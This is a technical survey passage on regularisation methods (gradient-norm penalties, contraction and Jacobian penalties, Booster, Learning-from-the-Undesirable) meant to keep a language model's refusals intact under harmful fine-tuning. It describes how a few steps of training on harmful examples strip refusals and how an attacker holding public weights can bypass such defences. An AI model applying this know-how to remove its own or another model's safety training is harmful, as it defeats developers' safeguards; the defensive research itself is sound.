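The gradient-norm penalty has a longer record. Barrett and Dherin had already studied it in 2021; Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, worked out how to compute it efficiently. The objective becomes

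$$\tilde{\mathcal L}(\theta)=\mathcal L(\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)\|^2 ,$$

where $\gamma>0$ sets the strength. To minimise it, gradient descent needs the gradient of the second term. Differentiating the squared length with respect to one weight $\theta_j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_j}\,\frac12\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2=\sum_i\frac{\partial^2\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_j\,\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_i}=(H\nabla\mathcal L)_j ,$$

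where $H$ is now the Hessian of the loss. For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store, but the penalty only needs its product with one vector.

Double backpropagation computes this Hessian-vector product exactly, by treating the whole calculation of the gradient as a function and backpropagating through it. The finite-difference method uses the fact that $Hg$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along $g$. With a batch $B$, the small set of examples used for one training step, it goes as follows:

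1. Compute $g=\nabla\mathcal L(\theta;B)$.
2. Step uphill to $\theta'=\theta+\varepsilon g$.
3. Compute $g'=\nabla\mathcal L(\theta';B)$ on the same batch.
4. Return to $\theta$ and update it to $\theta-\eta\left(g+\gamma\,\dfrac{g'-g}{\varepsilon}\right)$.

This is the forward version. The backward version steps downhill and uses $[\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta-\varepsilon g)]/\varepsilon$. Both need two gradient evaluations per update, while plain training needs one. A centred difference, which takes one step each way, is more accurate but needs a third evaluation.

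Karakida and colleagues counted matrix multiplications for a fully connected network with $L$ layers. An ordinary gradient takes about $3L$, the finite-difference method $6L$ and double backpropagation $9L$. On residual networks, finite differences were more than twice as fast as double backpropagation, a bigger gain than expected from the count. They also use less memory, because double backpropagation must store all the intermediate results of the first backward pass.

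Stability depends heavily on which loss the penalty uses. Karakida and colleagues penalise the gradient of the training loss, which is already zero at any smooth minimum, so the term can only influence which minimum training reaches. The gradient of a harmful loss can still be large there. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ lowers a loss by about $\eta\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2$, so penalising the harmful loss's gradient directly reduces how much the first step of harmful fine-tuning can lower that loss. *Antibody* (2026) makes the harmful loss flat around the aligned weights, and Booster (2024) penalises the drop in harmful loss after a simulated harmful step.

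### Errors in the estimate

Take a single weight with $\mathcal L=\theta^4/4$ at $\theta=1$. The gradient is $\theta^3=1$ and the curvature is $3\theta^2=3$, so the exact value of $H\nabla\mathcal L$ is 3. The forward estimate is

$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^3-1}{\varepsilon}=3+3\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2 ,$$

and the backward one is $3-3\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ they come to 3.31 and 2.71. The forward estimate is too high because, as Karakida and colleagues show, it equals the curvature averaged over the whole uphill step, times the gradient, and here the curvature increases on the way up. On a quadratic loss the curvature is constant and both versions are exact for every $\varepsilon$.

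All this favours a small $\varepsilon$, but computers store weights with limited precision, so a step that is too small is lost to rounding. The format bfloat16, common in the training of language models, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between $1/64$ and $1/32$, a range that includes 0.02, neighbouring numbers are $2^{-13}$ apart, or about 0.00012. If a weight near 0.02 moves by less than half of that, it rounds back to its original value. A larger step of 0.00007 is rounded up to 0.00012. When every weight rounds back, $\theta'$ equals $\theta$, the two gradients are equal and the estimated effect of the penalty is exactly zero, and the training run may give no sign of the problem.

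The one-weight example shows how fast the estimate deteriorates. Near 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart.

| $\varepsilon$ | backward, exact arithmetic | forward, exact arithmetic | forward, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.71 | 3.31 | 3.36 |
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 3.03 | 2.34 |
| 0.001 | 2.997 | 3.003 | 0 |

At $\varepsilon=0.01$ the weight should move to 1.01 but rounds to 1.0078. Dividing the change in the gradient by 0.0078, the step actually taken, instead of by 0.01 would give 3.00. This correction works for one weight, but with billions of weights, rounding also changes the direction of the step, because some weights move too far and others don't move at all.

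Subtracting the two nearly equal gradients adds further error, because dividing by $\varepsilon$ also magnifies their rounding errors. For functions whose values and derivatives are all of moderate size, the error from too large a step roughly equals the error from rounding when the step is about the square root of the relative rounding error. That step is about 0.06 for bfloat16 and 0.0002 for ordinary 32-bit numbers. Karakida and colleagues also saw the calculation become unstable when the uphill step was too small.

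The same problem affects the measurements of Evans and Tanner. On a ResNet18, a perturbation of total length 0.001 spreads over 11 million weights and moves each by about 0.0000003. Near 0.02, 32-bit numbers are about 0.000000002 apart, so they can represent this change, but a bfloat16 weight would not change at all. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, as much training software does, helps only if the forward pass uses that copy without first converting it to bfloat16.

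Both gradients must also come from the same batch. If the second one used a different batch $B'$, the difference would split into

$$\bigl[\nabla\mathcal L(\theta';B')-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta;B')\bigr]+\bigl[\nabla\mathcal L(\theta;B')-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta;B)\bigr].$$

The first bracket shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so dividing it by $\varepsilon$ leaves the curvature term. The second is the difference between two samples of data, which doesn't shrink with $\varepsilon$. If it is 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, dividing by $\varepsilon$ adds 5 to an estimate whose true value is 3. Dropout switches off random units during training, so both evaluations must also have the same units switched off. The output penalty has the same requirement, since otherwise it would measure how the outputs differ between inputs.

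Using one batch for both changes the penalty slightly. The average of $\|\nabla\mathcal L(\theta;B)\|^2$ over batches equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the batch gradients. So the penalty can stay positive at a minimum of the full loss if individual examples have different gradients there.

### The connection to sharpness-aware minimisation

Step 4 above can be written as $\theta-\eta\left[(1-\tfrac{\gamma}{\varepsilon})\,g+\tfrac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,g'\right]$, a mixture of the gradient at the current weights and the gradient uphill. If $\gamma=\varepsilon$, the first part drops out and the update uses only $g'$. This is SAM, whose update rule is

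$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L\!\left(\theta+\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right).$$

To first order, the worst point within distance $\rho$ of the weights lies in the direction of the gradient, which is why SAM normalises its step. It recomputes both $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ as $\rho/\|g\|$ at every step. The penalty part of its update is then about $\rho Hg/\|g\|$, the gradient of $\rho\|\nabla\mathcal L\|$. For small $\rho$, SAM therefore penalises the length of the gradient, while Karakida and colleagues penalise the squared length. In the one-weight example with $\rho=0.1$, SAM uses the gradient at 1.1, which is 1.331, while plain gradient descent uses a gradient of 1.

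Karakida and colleagues found the same calculation in flooding, a method that reverses the gradient whenever the training loss falls below a chosen level. One step up the loss followed by one step down changes the weights by $-\eta(g'-g)$ in total. This equals a descent step on the penalty with learning rate $\eta$, using the forward estimate of the penalty's gradient with $\varepsilon=\gamma=\eta$.

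### Effects on accuracy

Karakida and colleagues studied generalisation, meaning accuracy on data outside the training set. They trained image classifiers five times with each of many combinations of $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, and reported the best average test accuracy for each way of computing the penalty.

| network and dataset | forward | backward | double backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
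| four-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 58.6% | 58.3% | 57.6% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 71.2% | 70.3% |
| the same, with altered copies of the images | 81.2% | 80.2% | 80.3% |

The forward version did best every time, by about a point. Part of its lead over double backpropagation may come from hyperparameter selection, since double backpropagation has no $\varepsilon$ to tune and so was tried with fewer settings. But the backward version was tried with as many settings as the forward one, and at a fixed $\gamma$ the forward version with a large $\varepsilon$ still beat double backpropagation by more than a standard deviation.

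Surprisingly, the best results came at $\varepsilon$ around 0.1, where the forward estimate can be far from the true derivative, so its advantage cannot come from computing the stated penalty more accurately. Karakida and colleagues explain the advantage with a diagonal linear network, a model simple enough to solve on paper. In this model, the forward version strengthens the bias towards sparse solutions, which have few nonzero coefficients, as $\varepsilon$ grows from zero, and the backward version weakens it. The difference disappears in an ordinary linear model, where the curvature is constant. The best settings for the image classifiers were close to $\gamma=\varepsilon$, so the method that worked best in practice was nearly SAM.

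These experiments give a developer good reasons to use the forward difference, but they measured accuracy on new images at the trained weights, not stability when the weights change. A model can be accurate on new inputs and still stop refusing harmful requests after training on ten harmful examples.

### Learning-from-the-Undesirable

Nam, Kim and Jeong (2026) come closer to such a test in *Learning from the Undesirable*. Their method penalises changes inside a language model under a simulated bad update, and they fine-tuned the resulting model on harmful data. Their main purpose was to stop fine-tuning on small datasets from damaging a model's other abilities.

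At each training step the method attaches extra components to the model. By default these are LoRA matrices, small low-rank matrices added to a layer's weights. It then moves the extra components one step of length $\alpha$ in the direction that most increases the fine-tuning loss. The same text goes through the original and the perturbed model, and the objective penalises the difference between their activations:

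$$\ell_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\bigl\|\operatorname{detach}(h_{l,t})-h'_{l,t}\bigr\|^2 .$$

Here $\ell_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $h_{l,t}$ and $h'_{l,t}$ are the original and perturbed activations at layer $l$ and token $t$, $K$ is the number of layers, and $N$ is the number of tokens. "Detach" makes training treat $h_{l,t}$ as a constant. If the model is learning refusals, the simulated step makes refusals less likely, so training requires no harmful data.

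This resembles the output penalty, but it uses a gradient direction instead of random noise and activations instead of outputs, and it does not divide by the step length. Without that division, the penalty grows with $\lambda\alpha^2$ for small steps, so the effect of $\lambda$ depends on $\alpha$. *Learning from the Undesirable* (2025), the extended version of the paper, gives $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=5$ for most models but $\alpha=0.001$ and $\lambda=500$ for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which makes $\lambda\alpha^2$ a hundred times smaller for that model.

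The detach operation can give the penalty a nonzero gradient even when the sensitivity cannot be reduced. Suppose a model has one weight and output $w$, so its sensitivity to $w$ is 1 everywhere. With the perturbation $\delta$ held fixed, the penalty is $(w+\delta-w)^2=\delta^2$, and its gradient is correctly zero. If the second $w$ is detached, and so treated as a constant, the gradient becomes $2\delta$. Gradient descent then moves $w$ against $\delta$, which is downhill on the fine-tuning loss. Some of the penalty's effect may therefore come from extra training on the task rather than from reduced sensitivity.

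The method does fairly well at its main purpose. After fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, the average over three mathematics tests was 54.2 per cent, against 51.5 for plain fine-tuning and 53.3 for a version that Nam and colleagues describe as essentially SAM. Comparing the final output scores instead of the activations gave 53.9. Each step took three times as long as plain fine-tuning, or 1.7 times with a faster variant that shifts the activations directly. The gain depends strangely on the settings. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 or 1, the mathematics average was 48.1, below the 51.5 without any penalty. A penalty fifty times weaker than the chosen one ought to have little effect, so this drop of 3.4 points suggests that differences of a few points between single runs are weak evidence.

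For the safety test, Nam and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse, using 5,000 refusal examples from the BeaverTails dataset. They then fine-tuned it in the ordinary way for five steps on harmful answers from the same dataset and counted how often it complied with harmful requests.

| harmful requests | plain refusal training, before | after 5 steps | with the penalty, before | after 5 steps |
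|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI (330) | 2.7% | 34.8% | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| PureBad (100) | 3.0% | 55.0% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| AdvBench (500) | 0.2% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The best of four other methods reached 24.2 per cent on HEx-PHI and 37 per cent on PureBad, so the difference is much too large to be explained by noise of a few points. It is evidence that harmful training is slow over five steps, with one learning rate and one dataset. At the paper's usual batch size of 16, five steps cover 80 examples, which is within the range that Qi and colleagues needed to remove a model's refusals. But an attacker has no reason to stop at five steps. The scoring was also based only on refusal phrases, so it can miscount answers that refuse in other words or comply without being useful.

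The cause of the improvement is also unknown. The comparison with SAM covers mathematics but not harmful fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether matching activations was necessary or whether any uphill step during refusal training would have worked as well. Nam and colleagues checked that the activations were stable when noise was added to the inputs, but they did not report the response to weight changes, so we don't know whether the parameter Lipschitz constant fell.

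No published experiment seems to add an explicit parameter Lipschitz penalty to a language model and then fine-tune the model again, though one could exist under another name. Hua and colleagues penalised output changes in BERT-family language models, but they added noise to the word embeddings, the vectors that represent the input words, rather than to the weights. Among methods that target the loss, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) is probably the closest, since it studies sharpness-aware training before fine-tuning and what the model forgets afterwards. A small-scale experiment would not be hard to run. One could train the same model to refuse with and without $R_{\text{out}}$, measure $\sigma_1$ and the margins in both, and then fine-tune both on harmful data with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

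## Penalising contraction rates inside a network

Output and gradient-norm penalties act on a network's whole response to its weights. A developer can instead limit how much a disturbance grows as it passes through the network, whatever weight change caused it. The effect is easiest to calculate for a network that applies the same layer repeatedly until its internal state stops changing.

### How far a settled state can move

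Call the settled state $z$, so that $z = g(z;\theta)$, where $g$ is the layer and the input stays fixed. Suppose that $g$ is a contraction in $z$ with factor $c$, and that a weight perturbation $\Delta\theta$ changes the layer's output by at most $\beta\|\Delta\theta\|$ when $z$ is held still. With the new weights $\theta' = \theta+\Delta\theta$, the network settles at some other state $z'$. Then

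$$\|z'-z\| \le \|g(z';\theta')-g(z;\theta')\| + \|g(z;\theta')-g(z;\theta)\| \le c\,\|z'-z\| + \beta\|\Delta\theta\|,$$

and collecting the terms in $\|z'-z\|$ gives

$$\|z'-z\| \le \frac{\beta\,\|\Delta\theta\|}{1-c}.$$

For $\beta = 1$ and $\|\Delta\theta\| = 0.01$, the state moves by at most 0.1 if $c = 0.9$ and by at most 0.02 if $c = 0.5$. The factor $1/(1-c)$ is the sum $1 + c + c^2 + \dots$, because each pass through the layer adds the direct effect of the weight change and multiplies the effect of earlier passes by at most $c$.

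A layer $g = wz + b$ whose state $z$ is a single number reaches this bound exactly. It settles at $b/(1-w)$, which is 10 both for $(w,b) = (0.9, 1)$ and for $(0.5, 5)$. Adding 0.01 to $b$ moves the settled state to 10.1 when $w = 0.9$ and to 10.02 when $w = 0.5$.

Changing $w$ is more dangerous because $w$ is also the contraction factor. Adding 0.05 to $w$ moves the state from 10 to 20 if $w$ was 0.9, but only to 11.1 if $w$ was 0.5. The derivation uses the contraction factor at the new weights, which is 0.95 in the first case. The effect of $w$ at the old state is $\beta = 10$, so the new factor gives the correct shift of 10, while the old factor of 0.9 would give 5. Adding 0.1 to $w = 0.9$ raises the factor to 1, so the update is no longer a contraction. The state then grows by 1 at every pass and never settles, and the bound no longer applies.

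A lower $c$ reduces the movement of the settled state and also allows larger weight changes before the guarantee of contraction fails. Suppose a layer multiplies $z$ by a matrix $W$ and then applies a nonlinear function with slope at most 1. If the largest singular value of $W$ is $c$, the layer remains a contraction for every $\Delta W$ whose largest singular value is below $1-c$.

### Contraction analysis

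The underlying theorem, that a contraction has exactly one fixed point, goes back to Stefan Banach in 1922. Control engineers mostly took up the idea after Lohmiller and Slotine published *On Contraction Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* (1998), although mathematicians had obtained closely matching results in the 1950s. Lohmiller and Slotine studied systems that change continuously, $\dot x = F(x,t)$, and asked what happens to a very small gap $\delta$ between two neighbouring trajectories. The gap obeys $\dot\delta = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\delta$, and so

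$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\delta\|^2 = 2\,\delta^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\,\delta .$$

If the right-hand side is at most $-2\lambda\|\delta\|^2$ everywhere, for some $\lambda > 0$, the gap shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Any two trajectories then approach each other, and one can prove this without knowing where they end up.

Bullo, Coogan and colleagues show in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation* that the equilibrium moves by at most $\beta/\lambda$ per unit of parameter change. Setting $F = g - z$ turns a contraction factor $c$ into a rate $\lambda = 1-c$, which gives the same formula as the bound on the settled state. They also show that when parameters keep changing while the system runs, the state eventually lags behind the moving equilibrium by at most $\beta/\lambda^2$ times the speed of the change. With $\beta = 1$,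 that is 100 times the speed for $\lambda = 0.1$ and four times for $\lambda = 0.5$.

Both results require contraction at every parameter value, which fine-tuning can break, and one $\beta$ that holds at every state. Even the layer $wz+b$ violates the second condition, because the effect of changing $w$ is proportional to $z$.

### Jacobian regularisation of equilibrium models

Deep equilibrium models are networks of this settling kind, with a Transformer block or a few convolutions as the repeated layer. Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, added a penalty on how strongly the layer responds to its own state. They wanted to make the models faster and easier to train, and had no interest in later weight changes. Yet the quantity they penalised also governs the response to weights. Let $J_z = \partial g/\partial z$ at the settled state.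 Differentiating $z = g(z;\theta)$ with respect to the weights gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta} = (I-J_z)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}.$$

If the largest singular value of $J_z$ is at most $c < 1$, the inverse stretches no vector by more than a factor of $1/(1-c)$. This is the local form of the bound above.

Unpenalised models became less stable as they trained, and by the end the solver that finds the settled state could need more than three times as many passes through the layer. An equilibrium language model took about three times as long to train as Transformer-XL, an ordinary model of similar accuracy. Moving the normalisation step elsewhere in the layer made training diverge after about 25,000 steps. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, did not help; one language model trained with it began to diverge after 50,000 steps.

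The training objective with the penalty is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)+\gamma\,\frac{\|\epsilon^\top J_z\|^2}{d},\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I_d),$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the state and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The average of $\|\epsilon^\top J_z\|^2$ over random vectors $\epsilon$ is $\|J_z\|_F^2$, by the same calculation as for the output penalty. Backpropagation supplies $\epsilon^\top J_z$, and one random vector per example was enough because the batches were large. The penalty adds about as much computation as one more step of the solver in the backward pass, and raises memory use in training by roughly 30 per cent.

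| model and dataset | without penalty | passes | with penalty | passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| language model, WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 24.0 | 30 | 24.9 | 12 |
| the same, normalisation moved | diverged | 30 | 24.5 | 14 |
| image classifier, CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 93.6% | 17 | 93.1% | 6 |
| small classifier, ImageNet (accuracy) | 75.4% | 27 | 74.5% | 14 |
| large classifier, ImageNet (accuracy) | 77.5% | 30 | 76.8% | 15 |

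Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. The penalty cut the number of passes by about half or more in each of these models, with a small loss of accuracy, and reduced the language model's training time from 3.1 to 1.5 times that of Transformer-XL. Stopping the unpenalised language model after 12 passes raised its perplexity to 29.2, so the penalty must have changed the model itself. Bai and colleagues say that the penalty eases the growing instability without fundamentally solving it, and that too large a $\gamma$ reduces accuracy.

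None of this guarantees that $c$ is below 1. After division by $d$, the penalty is the average squared singular value of $J_z$, which can be small even when one singular value is large. In the language model $d$ was about 110,000 for each example, so a penalty of 0.01 would allow a singular value of 33. Bai and colleagues chose not to require a contraction because they thought it might restrict too severely what the model can represent. A good solver can find a settled state even where simply repeating the layer diverges.

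They instead checked the spectral radius of $J_z$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and found that the penalty kept it under control. A spectral radius below 1 means that plain repetition converges from nearby states, but it doesn't guarantee that the settled state moves little when the weights change slightly. For example, a state with two entries might settle at $z_1 = 10z_2 + b_1$ and $z_2 = b_2$. The spectral radius is then 0 and the state settles after two passes, yet adding 0.01 to $b_2$ moves $z_1$ by 0.1.

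Training a 200-parameter equilibrium model with $\gamma$ at 0, 2 and 4 produced almost the same function, but the layer was much flatter with the penalty. Similarly, the pairs $(0.9, 1)$ and $(0.5, 5)$ both settle at 10, but the second contracts more strongly. Noise of a fixed size on $b$ moves the second pair's settled state only one-fifth as far. The benefit is limited, however, because the layer with the stronger contraction needs a larger $b$ to reach the same state, so raising $b$ by 1 per cent moves both settled states to 10.1.

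Later work extended the penalty or replaced it. *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* (2021) penalises $J_z$ at a randomly chosen point on the way to the settled state, not only at the end, because its solver could take more than 80 steps. This might also help when weights change, since the settled state then moves to places where a penalty applied only at the old one had no direct effect. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato and Iiduka, 2026) modifies each operation in the layer to limit its Lipschitz constant with respect to the state.

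*Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) computes the weights from a set of free parameters in a way that always satisfies the constraint, so ordinary training on those parameters cannot violate it. For a developer worried about accidental damage, this is better than a penalty, which has no effect after training ends. It doesn't stop an attacker from breaking the constraint, because they can compute the weights once and then train them directly. Bai and colleagues object that such constructions scale poorly and allow only particular kinds of layer.

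### Estimating the factor from two nearby states

The contraction factor, like the parameter Lipschitz constant, can be estimated with finite differences. Keep the input and the weights fixed, choose a direction $v$ of length 1 in the space of states, and compute

$$\hat c = \frac{\|g(z+\delta v;\theta)-g(z;\theta)\|}{\delta}$$

for a small $\delta$. This takes two evaluations of the layer. No pair of states can give a ratio above the true $c$ of the region that contains them. A single ratio above 1 therefore disproves the contraction, but ratios below 1, however many, do not prove it.

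As with weights, a random direction usually misses the worst one. To find it, one can alternate between this finite difference and backpropagation, as Evans and Tanner do for the parameter Jacobian. Bai and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong with a fixed direction. An earlier penalty, by Linsley and colleagues (2020), looked only at the column sums of the Jacobian. For

$$J_z=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

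these sums are zero and so is the penalty. Moving the state along $(1,1)$ indeed changes nothing, but the layer stretches a move along $(1,-1)$ by a factor of 4.

A finite-difference version of the whole penalty is also possible. Replace $v$ by a Gaussian vector $\epsilon$ and use

$$\frac{\|g(z+\delta\epsilon;\theta)-g(z;\theta)\|^2}{\delta^2 d}.$$

To first order, this penalty has the same average as the one from Bai and colleagues, but it uses one extra forward evaluation in place of their backward product. Otherwise it works like the output penalty and has the same problem with rounding.

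### What strict bounds cost in transformers

Most language models pass the state through a fixed number of different layers instead of iterating until it settles, and the input enters only at the start. Strong contraction at every layer would therefore shrink the differences between inputs, as well as disturbances, until little was left to distinguish the inputs. An equilibrium model receives its input at every pass, so its settled state can depend on the input however strong the contraction is. For an ordinary network, a more realistic aim is to limit how much the layers amplify disturbances.

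Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured what this costs. They rebuilt the Transformer from parts with a known Lipschitz bound. They removed layer normalisation, rescaled attention, and replaced the usual sum of a layer's input $x$ and its correction with the weighted average

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\text{block}(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. If the block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the average. After every training step they also limited the norm of each weight matrix, a rescaled version of its largest singular value, to a chosen maximum. One method divides the whole matrix by a constant; another, called a soft cap, reduces mainly the singular values that are too large. A bound for the whole network then follows by adding and multiplying the bounds of its parts.

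They trained models of 145 million parameters on internet text and measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly.

| largest weight norm allowed | Lipschitz bound | accuracy | training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 (soft cap) | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| no limit, standard design | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

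The model whose bound was held below 10 was only slightly more than half as accurate as the baseline. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text, and the bound rose to $10^{264}$. Keeping the bound low did much less harm in a small experiment. A model with 2 million parameters trained on Shakespeare kept its bound below 2 and had a lower loss than a published baseline, though that baseline may have been poorly tuned.

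The bound is huge because it multiplies worst cases that need not occur together. With weight norms of 16, one feedforward block can have a bound of $16\times16 = 256$, and the bound for attention also grows with the size of the activations it receives. The largest activation Newhouse and colleagues observed in the $10^{264}$ model was 160, against 148,480 in the baseline. This suggests that the network's true sensitivity is far below the bound, but a bound this large is still useless as a guarantee.

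### From inputs to weights

All these bounds concern changes in the input. They still have consequences for weights because, as Newhouse and colleagues point out, the response to the weights of an early part of a network depends on how strongly the later part responds to its input. Suppose that a matrix $W$ receives the activations $z$ and that the rest of the network has a Lipschitz constant $L_{\text{later}}$. Changing $W$ by $\Delta W$ then changes the output by at most

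$$L_{\text{later}}\,\|\Delta W\|\,\|z\|.$$

A bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant does not limit how strongly its output responds to a change in one weight matrix. The two-weight network $f = w_2w_1x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to its input at both $(w_1, w_2) = (0.1, 10)$ and $(10, 0.1)$, but the part after $w_1$ multiplies by 10 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second. Newhouse and colleagues limit every matrix separately, which is more useful. In their 10-Lipschitz model, no activation has a norm above 1 and the later layers cannot amplify much, so the response to a small change in any one matrix must be moderate. They did not measure that response. In the model that matched the baseline, a weight bound built from the same norms would presumably be extremely large too, so the distance it shows the weights can safely move would be practically zero.

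The limits also hold only while someone enforces them. Newhouse and colleagues apply theirs after each training step, but anyone who fine-tunes the published weights can omit this. Their optimizer, Muon, changes a matrix's norm by at most the learning rate per step, so a hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.01 could raise a norm from 1 to 2. AdamW, the more common optimizer, has no such fixed limit on its updates.

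Bai and colleagues and Newhouse and colleagues test speed, accuracy, stable training and resistance to altered inputs. Neither group reports fine-tuning its finished models on new data to see whether the old behaviour survived, so their experiments give no direct evidence that a contraction penalty would preserve a model's refusals.

The theory gives only modest grounds for expecting a contraction penalty to keep behaviour stable when an attacker retrains the network. Moving the settled state of $wz+b$ from 10 to 12 requires adding 0.2 to $b$ if $w = 0.9$ and 1 if $w = 0.5$. The stronger contraction makes the necessary change five times as large, but an attacker can achieve it by training longer or with a higher learning rate. Contraction may even help the attacker by making the model easier to train, including on harmful data. Bai and colleagues introduced their penalty partly because, without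 it, gradients were very noisy and training sometimes diverged.

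## Booster and later methods that weaken a harmful training step

*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) targets the attacker's training steps, whereas a contraction penalty acts on disturbances inside the network. The researchers first fine-tuned an aligned Llama-2-7B separately on harmful examples and on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Training on SST2 hardly changed how often the model gave harmful answers, but training on harmful examples quickly lowered its loss on such examples, including ones outside the training set. They concluded that the steps taken on harmful data cause the damage, and looked for weights from which such a step lowers that loss only slightly.

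These methods were designed for a fine-tuning service. A company aligns a model, a customer uploads a dataset with some harmful examples in it, and the company trains on all of it with its usual settings. The customer never holds the weights and cannot choose the learning rate, so this is easier than protecting a model with public weights.

### A Lipschitz penalty on the harmful loss

Write $h(\theta)$ for the harmful loss and $g = \nabla h(\theta)$ for its gradient. Booster minimises

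$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\left[h(\theta)-h\!\left(\theta-\alpha\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)\right].$$

The bracket is the drop in harmful loss after one simulated harmful step of length $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Expanding the second $h$ around $\theta$ gives

$$h(\theta)-h\!\left(\theta-\alpha\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)=\alpha\|g\|-\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{g^\top H g}{\|g\|^2}+\dots,$$

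where $H$ is the Hessian of $h$. For small $\alpha$ the first term dominates, and the objective is approximately $\mathcal L_{\text{align}}+\lambda\alpha\|\nabla h\|$.

Booster penalises a finite-difference estimate of the harmful loss's local Lipschitz constant, $\|\nabla h\|$, obtained by dividing the drop by $\alpha$. Huang and colleagues present their term as a limit on the attack's progress. They mention only briefly that the gradient-norm penalty Zhao and colleagues used in 2022 to improve generalisation reduces to a similar form.

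In Lipschitz terms, Booster penalizes only the average slope of the harmful loss along one short step, which is the drop in loss divided by $\alpha$. The loss may be much steeper elsewhere, and a small slope doesn't mean that the model's outputs respond weakly to weight changes.

Normalising the step keeps the penalty from fading as the gradient shrinks. With a step of $\alpha g$, the drop would be about $\alpha\|g\|^2$, so it would shrink with the gradient. There is also a practical reason to penalise the drop in the harmful loss instead of its level. TAR, a defence that Tamirisa and colleagues released about a month before Booster, is designed to keep a harmful loss high after a simulated attack. When Huang and colleagues tried a similar term, the harmful loss exploded and the model ended up repeating a single word.

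### One training step

Each step of Booster goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the alignment loss on a batch of harmful prompts with safe answers.
2. Compute $g$, the gradient of the harmful loss, on a batch of harmful prompts with harmful answers.
3. Move temporarily to $\theta' = \theta-\alpha g/\|g\|$ and compute the harmful gradient $g'$ there, on the same harmful batch.
4. Return to $\theta$ and update it to $\theta-\eta\left[\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda(g-g')\right]$.

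The exact gradient of the penalty has one more term, because the direction of the simulated step also changes with $\theta$. Huang and colleagues drop this term to avoid second derivatives. Dropping it has little effect when $\alpha$ is small because, to first order, the step already points in the direction that lowers $h$ most. Turning the step slightly therefore has an effect proportional to $\alpha^2$, while $g-g'$ is proportional to $\alpha$. Apart from scaling, $g-g'$ is the backward difference that Karakida and colleagues studied, applied to a harmful loss, and it has the same rounding problems.

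Step 4 pushes the harmful loss down at the current weights and up at the attacked weights. This may explain a result that Huang and colleagues found strange: Booster raised the harmful loss only from 1.58 to 1.74, while ordinary refusal training raised it to 3.92. If these are averages per token, a typical token of a harmful answer has a probability of about 18 per cent under Booster and 2 per cent after ordinary training. An attacker therefore starts from a lower harmful loss under Booster, but reduces it more slowly.

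Computing three gradients per step increased alignment time from 0.54 to 1.86 hours and memory use by 8.5 gigabytes. The company aligns the model only once, and later fine-tuning takes no longer than before.

### Results on partly harmful data

In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B with 5,000 refusal examples and 5,000 harmful ones from BeaverTails, training LoRA matrices of rank 32. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, by default 100 harmful and 900 from SST2, for 20 passes (2,000 steps in batches of ten) at a learning rate of 0.00001. To compute the harmful score, they gave the model 1,000 unseen harmful prompts and measured the percentage of its answers that a moderation model flagged.

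The Booster paper compares Booster with plain refusal training and three other defences. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. Vaccine trains the model to refuse while disturbing its activations. Lisa works during fine-tuning, alternating between the customer's data and refusal examples. The table gives harmful scores for different shares of harmful examples.

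| method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain refusal training | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
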